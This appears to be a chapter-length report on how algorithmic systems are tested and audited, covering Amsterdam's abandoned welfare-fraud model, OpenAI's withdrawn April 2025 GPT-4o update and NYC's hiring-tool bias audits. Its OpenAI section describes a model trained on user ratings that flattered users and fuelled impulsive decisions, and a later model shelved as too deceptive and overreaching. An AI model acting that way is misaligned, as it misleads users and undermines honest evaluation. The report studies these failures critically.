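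The city said Groot Wassink stopped because it could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. He also gave the council a political reason, saying that he "would have found it very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Compared with the product teams in the interview studies, he had less to gain from a launch and more to lose from a scandal.

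The city had not decided in advance how certain it needed to be that an algorithm was free of bias. That autumn, its audit office urged the executive to discuss this question with the council. The executive agreed to do so in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter sent six weeks before the announcement. The executive also agreed to require its own approval for high-risk algorithms, but rejected a general ban on algorithms as undesirable and unnecessary.

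The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The work was not a response to the EU AI Act, which came later and classifies systems for assessing welfare eligibility as high-risk.

### Did the process work?

On a favourable reading, the test worked. The city looked for bias, tried to correct it, piloted the model on a limited number of people and abandoned a project it had spent years on. In tests on past data, the model had seemed both fairer and more accurate than the city's caseworkers, and the city would have adopted it if the pilot had not shown otherwise.

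The less favourable reading is that the city spent 20 months and much of its budget reaching a conclusion that welfare recipients had given it in March 2022. On its research site, the city calls their participation "crucial" and says the final decision reflected their concerns. The city stopped because the model might be biased, so the decision did reflect their worry about discrimination, but it did not reflect their objection to the aim of scoring every applicant. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept the model despite that objection.

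Both readings seem right. The pilot was a reasonable way to find out whether the model worked, but it could not settle whether the city should use such a model at all. That was a political question, and the city would have done better to put it to the elected council before building anything. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of that council, wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to speak with residents in person. De Zwart suggested a different algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

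The recipients' objection arguably should not have decided the matter. De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have accepted the model, and rejecting it did not make the existing process fair. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, was uncomfortable with this because many criticisms of the model also applied to the caseworkers. Van der Vliet said her council had always called the old process discriminatory.

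The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city presents the consultation as an example for other projects but warns that it will sometimes decide against citizens' advice. The city has also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

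## OpenAI's release and withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025

Amsterdam's alderman ended Smart Check after a live trial went badly. OpenAI faced a less clear choice in April 2025, when it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The update did well in the company's tests and in a trial with users, but some employees who talked to it thought something was off. OpenAI released it anyway, and within days began withdrawing it because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

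Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that pursues people's approval, sometimes by exploiting quirks in how they judge answers instead of improving them. In a mild case, a user jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The updated model could also fuel a user's anger or encourage impulsive decisions, and OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem.

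OpenAI published two accounts within days of the withdrawal. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed training that relied too much on short-term user feedback. In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also described the checks before launch and admitted that testers had raised concerns. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), is a useful check on both accounts and draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

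OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not working as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

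### How OpenAI trained and checked the update

OpenAI updates a model partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to give the kind of answer that scores well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to favor answers that agree with them.

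OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI's engineers tested it alone.

The next table shows what OpenAI checked before launch. The safety test result comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the other results come from OpenAI.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
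| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline tests on prepared datasets | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model came across in practice | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
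| Sycophancy test | | None existed |

The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered deliberate misuse of the model. OpenAI also had some tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse, because the company's Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Some OpenAI employees were researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

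In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. Employees called the winning version HH. Four of them said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

This result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the update and to judge it. If users rate flattering answers highly, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, and testing with their ratings makes the flattery look like an improvement. The experts who judged the hospital software by how well it predicted cost made a similar mistake.

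The sources differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and to prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy internally without recording it as a formal objection.

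Outsiders may eventually learn more. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Seven lawsuits from November 2025 concern GPT-4o more generally. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released the model too early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to the Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), which cites the Associated Press. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

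### Why good numbers outweighed the warning

OpenAI writes that "we" decided to launch the update and does not name the people who made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say that he made the final decision. The testers could object to the launch but not veto it, and nobody outside the company had a say.

OpenAI considered whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It decided that users' positive reactions mattered more. Willison (2025), a technology blogger, thought the company's biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and A/B tests more weight than the testers' judgment.

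Nobody had measured sycophancy, so the update had no bad score for it, which under this way of deciding had the same effect as passing a test. The testers had only their unease to weigh against several favourable scores. It would have been more useful to treat that unease as a sign that the company's tests had left something out.

OpenAI could have investigated the testers' concerns without abandoning the update. It could have asked them to write down what bothered them, built a rough test from their examples and compared the new version with the old one. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so a short delay would probably have done it little harm. There is still a case for its decision to launch, since expert testers are few, their judgement is partly a matter of taste, and a company that delayed every update because someone disliked its tone would release very little.

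People at OpenAI also knew of the general danger. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, tested how an earlier model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found some of the answers disturbing. She told the Times that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

A warning from a study of heavy users also met the kind of resistance that staff describe in the interview studies. In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that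 some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. OpenAI did not take up the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

### Did OpenAI change its launch process?

In its second account, OpenAI promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process;
- treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B results looked good;
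- give more weight to testers' judgement;
- let volunteers try some updates before launch;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI kept the first promise within about three months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its next main model, included a sycophancy test on which lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, and the two main versions of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

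The A/B figures are more convincing because they come from real conversations, but OpenAI did not publish how common sycophantic answers had been beforehand. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. A model can learn to give answers that score well, much as the April update had learned to give answers that pleased users, so a low score is weaker evidence if it comes from the same scoring method used in training.

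OpenAI also released GPT-5 in August without a launch test for emotional reliance, although it had mentioned its research on the subject in May. Nor did it have a launch test for conversations with users who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results of both tests, which the company wrote later and ran on the August model. On a scale where 1 means that no answer broke the company's rules, the August model scored 0.507 for emotional reliance and 0.273 for mental health. An updated model released in October scored 0.976 and 0.926. OpenAI built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low scores were partly by design and do not represent ordinary conversations.

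In November 2025, OpenAI added both tests to its standard review before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deception and on simulated conversations about mental health, but no separate heading for sycophancy under safety, health or alignment. OpenAI may test for it under another name. By October 2026, the company was reporting results on a further test, MentalHealthBench, listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). OpenAI has also introduced formal release reviews and safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe.

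In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what users had asked, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. This is the best evidence of change, because in early 2025 a poor result for deception would probably not have blocked a launch.

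But GPT-6.1 Astra had scored badly on tests, so OpenAI could base its decision on the scores. Its promise to stop a launch when the numbers look good and only the testers are worried is harder to keep, and there seems to be no public example of that. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the cancellation but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

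Commercial pressure also remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told employees that users were not connecting with the safer GPT-5 and declared a "Code Orange". One goal was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had also favoured HH partly because users returned to it.

### What clean tests cannot rule out

A better launch process can catch common faults, but rare ones may not appear in any reasonable number of tests. Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of its uses, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

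(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the system could still fail as often as once in 1,000 uses, or up to 10,000 times in 10 million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but these trials alone cannot establish that. Lowering the upper bound to one failure in 10,000 uses would take 30,000 trials without a failure.

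ChatGPT has so many users that even a very small percentage of them is a large number of people. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. These are signs of illness rather than failures of the model, but a trial could easily miss such a vulnerable group. A trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about an even chance of including none of them.

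The bound holds only if the trials resemble real use, and they often do not. A tester may try a few short exchanges, while some users talk to ChatGPT for hours a day. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Suppose 2% of real conversations are long and one in ten of those fails, but the 3,000 trials that found no failures were all short. Ten million conversations would then produce 20,000 failures, twice as many as the bound appears to allow.

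People also find new uses for a product after its makers have designed the tests. OpenAI said that users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. A test with 3,000 messages from 100 people also provides less information than one with 3,000 messages from 3,000 people, because messages from the same person may not be independent.

The bound also holds only if testers recognise a failure when they see one, and that condition failed in April 2025. The sycophancy was common enough for users to complain almost at once, so the A/B test was not too small to detect it, and a larger test would only have collected more approval.

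### Monitoring and withdrawal

Tests before launch will miss some harms, so a company also has to look for harm afterwards and be able to withdraw a system quickly. OpenAI handled the withdrawal well in April 2025, restoring the earlier version within about five days of starting the rollout, while the companies in the facial-analysis audit took months to release new versions.

OpenAI's monitoring was narrower than it needed to be. In March, people had written to the company's leaders about conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to understand them as no human had. But its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. The withdrawn update was in use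 for only a few days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions.

One of those versions was GG, the March update that OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to restore an older version because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

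A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people. OpenAI expanded the update from a small trial to all its users in two days. If it had paused for a week at 1% of its 500 million weekly users, about 5 million people would have tried the update, still enough for complaints to surface.

Withdrawing a system also gets harder once people are attached to it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, brought it back after users objected, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). The most recent fixed version of GPT-4o that OpenAI has made available dates from November 2024, so outside researchers cannot test the April update themselves and have to rely on what OpenAI and its employees have said about it.

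## New York City's yearly bias audit for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in December 2021, bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. OpenAI chose which tests to run on its update and which results to publish, but the law, at least on paper, leaves employers neither choice. It is a lifecycle audit requirement because the duty applies before the first use and again every year. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

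The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules. It held two rounds of public comment, postponed the start twice, and began enforcement on 5 July 2023.

### What employers have to do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

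A tool that only screens CVs can be covered, even when people make the final choice. According to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC DCWP, 2023), software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply is not covered, because those people haven't yet applied for a particular job.

An employer with a covered tool has three duties:

- It must make sure that an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year.
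- It must publish the date of the audit, a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool, on the jobs section of its website.
- It must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it uses such a tool and what the tool assesses. The notice has to explain how to ask for an alternative, but the employer need not offer one.

The law bars anyone who helped build or sell the tool from auditing it, along with anyone who works for the employer or the vendor or has a financial interest in either. But the employer or the vendor still chooses and hires the auditor, and the city has no list of approved auditors.

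The fines are modest for a large company. The law's text on intro.nyc sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year. The total could be higher for an employer that sends no notices, because the New York City Administrative Code (2021) also counts each missing notice as a separate violation. On a literal reading, 1,000 missing notices after a first offence would bring fines of $500,000 to $1.5 million.

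These fines don't depend on what an audit finds. An employer whose audit suggests discrimination can publish the figures and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but the department doesn't enforce them and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

### The impact ratio

An audit has to compare groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. If the tool selects people, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who moved forward. The impact ratio is then:

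impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants.

American employers already knew this ratio from the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline under which enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and courts don't treat it as the definition of discrimination. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation without the threshold. In one of the department's own examples of a valid audit, for a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", the lowest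 ratio is 0.33, for Asian women.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving out a threshold. That example includes only 12 Asian women, of whom three scored above the median. If each had an even chance of doing so, three or fewer would score above it about 7% of the time. An audit that reports 14 combinations of sex and race is more likely to include at least one alarming figure by chance, so an automatic ban at 0.8 would sometimes punish employers for random variation. A threshold would also encourage employers to adjust their data until they met it.

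New York could have required auditors to test for statistical significance, which would have dealt with small groups. It could also have required an explanation or a second audit after a low ratio, without going as far as a ban. It did neither. By contrast, the court settlement over Meta's housing advertisements set numeric targets.

The scoring version of the ratio has a further weakness because it uses the median score as its cutoff. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) criticise this as unrealistic because employers rarely interview exactly the top half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 15 men and five women, the ratio of interview rates, which is the one that matters to the applicants, is 0.33. The auditor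 need not report it.

The audits also leave out age, disability and pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Groves and colleagues, who read the public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying had shaped both this omission and the definition of a covered tool.

### An audit before use that needs data from use

An employer cannot use a hiring tool until it has been audited, but the rules require the audit to use historical data, meaning data from employers' actual use of the tool on applicants. An employer about to use a tool for the first time has none. The department therefore allowed substitutes, and its final rule gives three examples.

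| Employer's situation | Data the audit may use |
| --- | --- |
| Has never used the tool | Other employers' historical data, or test data |
| Has used it for six months, with too little data for a statistically significant audit | Other employers' historical data together with its own, or test data |
| Has used it for three years, with enough data | Its own historical data, alone or pooled with other employers' data |

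Test data means any data that isn't historical data. The department decided not to set requirements for it, so that good practice could develop in a new field. The published summary only has to explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from.

For a new product that no employer has tried, test data is therefore the only option, and the vendor and auditor can make the first audit as weak as they like. Real evidence can also take a long time to arrive. In the second example, an employment agency has used a tool for six months, relying on a ten-month-old audit based on test data, and needs a new audit within two months. If it still had too little data and chose test data again, that audit would be valid for another year. The agency could then use the tool for about 20 months before any audit included results for real applicants.

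Using other employers' data is better because it comes from real people. But the tool had to be used on those people before anyone could measure its effects, and one employer's results may not show how the tool will perform for another, since employers set different cut-off scores and hire for different jobs. The department does not require the pooled data to come from similar positions.

Pooling can also hide a problem at an employer that contributed its own data. In an invented example, two employers use the same tool, and each receives equal numbers of applications from Black and White people.

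| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large employer | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 520 of 1,100 | 540 of 1,100 | 0.96 |

The small employer selects Black applicants at half the rate of White ones but can lawfully publish a ratio of 0.96. Something similar may happen in practice. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

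Amsterdam's limited pilot of its welfare model did better on this point without such a law. New York could have asked for something similar, such as an audit after the first few hundred applicants.

### What 155 students found

About four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues checked how many of 391 employers were complying. The employers came from a random sample of companies, mostly ones that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. The researchers recruited 155 Cornell students to act as job seekers. For each employer, a student spent up to 30 minutes searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for an audit report or a notice.

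The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both.

The study found no audit report for about 95% of employers, but that doesn't establish how many broke the law. Some may not use hiring software at all. Others may use it but have decided that the law doesn't cover it, for example because recruiters give the score no more weight than an interview. Some may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have decided that publishing a finished audit was too risky. Others may have sent their notices by email or put their reports somewhere the students didn't look. Some of these employers would be violating the law and others would not, but an outsider can't tell which from their websites.

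Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" when the public can't tell whether an employer that hasn't posted an audit is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law applies to. This uncertainty comes from the law's narrow definition of a covered tool. Two employers can use the same software, but only one will need an audit if the other tells its recruiters to give the score less weight. Applicants can't see that difference, and the department can't either unless it investigates the company.

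Employers' answers support this reading. The researchers wrote to the companies in the sample, and of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere. This is one of the few known cases in which the law changed how a company hires. It is hard to say whether applicants benefited, because nobody audits the recruiters who took over.

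The law was also meant to let applicants read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, but few will manage to do so. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for notices and 19 looking for audit reports. They often mistook privacy policies or diversity statements for these documents, and only 31% of the items they recorded as possible audit reports were real ones. The reports themselves were mostly tables of rates and ratios, and none explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

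### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools. The organisations included about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage applications, though the law would not cover some of that software.

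Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. For the remaining 9%, the researchers couldn't tell.

Some audits used test data that provided no information about the hiring tool. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. If every group's scores come from the same random process, about half of each group will score above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 however badly the real tool treats people. In another case, the test data gave every group an identical selection rate. Such audits can still satisfy a requirement to calculate impact ratios.

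How common low ratios appear depends on whether one counts ratios or audits. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in their smaller collection, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one in 53% of audits. Part of the difference is that a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%. Some of the low ratios probably come from small groups and mean little. All of them came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

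The published audits may also be more favourable than the unpublished ones. An employer with a bad result has several ways to avoid posting it, including reconsidering whether the law covers its tool. Wright and colleagues suggest selective publication as one possible reason for the high ratios they found, and measurement error as another.

In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date on which the employer began using the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose it. Without that date, outsiders can't check whether the audit came before the tool's first use on an applicant, which is the main thing the law was meant to guarantee. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because no group can have a higher rate than the most selected group. Most of these audits came from one firm, which used a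 different comparison group.

Yearly updates were also inconsistent. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some of the newer reports seemed to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones. Employers sometimes posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier results. Outsiders need both versions to see whether a tool has improved, but the city keeps no public archive.

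Several companies nonetheless presented their audits as proof of fairness, which is audit washing. One audit that relied entirely on test data came with a traffic-light dashboard that showed only green. A vendor wrote that its audit had made sure its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version left out how many people were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

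### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants can decline to state their race or sex, and many do. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The auditor has to report the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the ratios. The department also forbids auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex, for instance with software.

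Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing applicants could matter. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and another *x* applicants belong to no known group. The lowest possible selection rate for the group assumes that all *x* belong to it and that the employer rejected them all. The highest assumes that all *x* belong to it and that the employer selected them all:

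s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Dividing both ends by the rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

For example, suppose the most selected group has a selection rate of 0.50. Of the 100 applicants known to belong to a second group, 45 were selected, so that group's published ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90, which is above four fifths. Another 50 applicants did not state their group.

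- At worst, the rate is 45 ÷ 150 = 0.30, and the ratio is 0.60.
- At best, the rate is 95 ÷ 150 ≈ 0.63, and the ratio is about 1.27.

A ratio of 1.27 would mean that this group had overtaken the top one. The auditor would then have to reverse the comparison, and the former top group would have a ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 0.79. The published figure of 0.90 is therefore compatible with a disadvantage for either group.

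Both extremes are unlikely, because people of every group leave the question blank and an employer would probably not reject or select all of them. A milder assumption is that the unknown applicants are distributed among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If this group made up a fifth of the known applicants, ten of the 50 unknown applicants would belong to it. In the table's third approach, the auditor reports how many applicants of unknown group were selected (20) and rejected (30). The top group's rate stays at 0.50 in all three rows.

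| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All belong to this group, with any outcome | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Ten belong to this group, with any outcome | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Any number belong to this group, but 20 of the 50 were selected | 0.69 | 1.08 |

The choice makes a large difference in the real audits too. Under the extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% under the milder one. Both figures count ratios that *could* be low if the unknown applicants had done badly, so neither estimates how many tools discriminate. The milder assumption is more sensible, but it is still doubtful. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on how employers collect demographic data and concluded that the unknown applicants are unlikely to resemble the known ones as closely as this assumption requires. For example, a group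 that expects discrimination might be more reluctant to answer.

The third row requires no guess about who the unknown applicants are, because the employer already knows whether it selected them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report it, and requiring this would be an easy improvement to the law.

### The auditors' and employers' side

Groves and colleagues interviewed people who carry out these audits. Gerchick and colleagues, summarising the interviews, report that many auditors had serious trouble getting the data they thought they needed. The auditors also worried that a law so open to interpretation would reward bad actors, who could pick the most flattering data or comply in a way that defeats the law's purpose. An auditor who insists on real data could lose work to one who accepts random numbers.

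Auditors have limited access partly because the law puts the whole responsibility for the audit on the employer. Most employers rent their hiring tools from vendors, which train and maintain the models, and neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's training data or systems. Wright and colleagues explain that a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. An employer can ask its vendor to arrange an audit, and many vendors do, but the vendor then again controls what the auditor sees.

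Employers can also fairly object to the incentives. An honest employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, and no federal body has promised to protect companies that publish because a local law requires it. A competitor that decides its tool isn't covered takes on much less risk. A discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines, so Wright and colleagues argue that employers have a strong reason not to find out how their tools perform.

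Federal pressure on employers may be weakening. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the rule against practices that burden some groups without measuring what the job requires. Burrows regards that rule as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring. If it loses force, employers will face less legal risk when they publish a low ratio, but publishing it will also matter less.

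### Enforcement

The department relied mainly on complaints. It asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know. Applicants also can't sue under Local Law 144.

In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. She added that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and would continue with an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

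The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department received two complaints in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. It also reports that only three of the staff's 12 test calls to report a problem with a hiring tool reached the right place.

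Twelve calls are a small sample, but if nine of them were misdirected, the number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of violations. The 17 cases are harder to interpret because they are potential violations, and some of the companies might have had a lawful explanation that wasn't visible from outside. Still, the difference between 17 and one suggests that the department was missing faults in documents anyone could read.

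Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI, carries out bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's warning to clients that November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and analytics, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws, including this one.

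There is little sign yet that hiring tools are a priority. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025, and none seems to have become public since. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still discussed the law under the heading "Enforcement Gaps". The rules appear unchanged. The department's page on the law, NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still stated that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

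More inspectors could find employers that have no audit and demand to see how recruiters use a score, which would remove some of the uncertainty that Wright and colleagues describe. But this law would not let them act against an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.33 and keeps using the tool. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers be required to register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. Registration would establish whether the audit came first, but the agency would also need standards for test data, because without them the registered results would be unreliable.

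## Meta's housing advertisements: outside review every four months

New York's law requires no particular audit result, but a June 2022 court settlement set numeric targets for Meta, which owns Facebook. Meta had to build a system that shows housing advertisements in the United States more evenly by sex and race, and let an outside firm check the figures every four months. If Meta missed the targets, a judge could order a remedy.

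### From the first finding to the settlement

In October 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers stop people of particular races from seeing housing ads. The Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, also covers advertising. A year later, ProPublica found that advertisers could still exclude groups including African Americans, Muslims and people interested in wheelchair ramps.

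These findings concerned targeting, the advertiser's choice of audience. Even when an advertiser targets everyone equally, discrimination can also arise in delivery, when Facebook's software decides who in that audience sees the ad. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which a gender-neutral job ad reached fewer women because advertising to women costs more.

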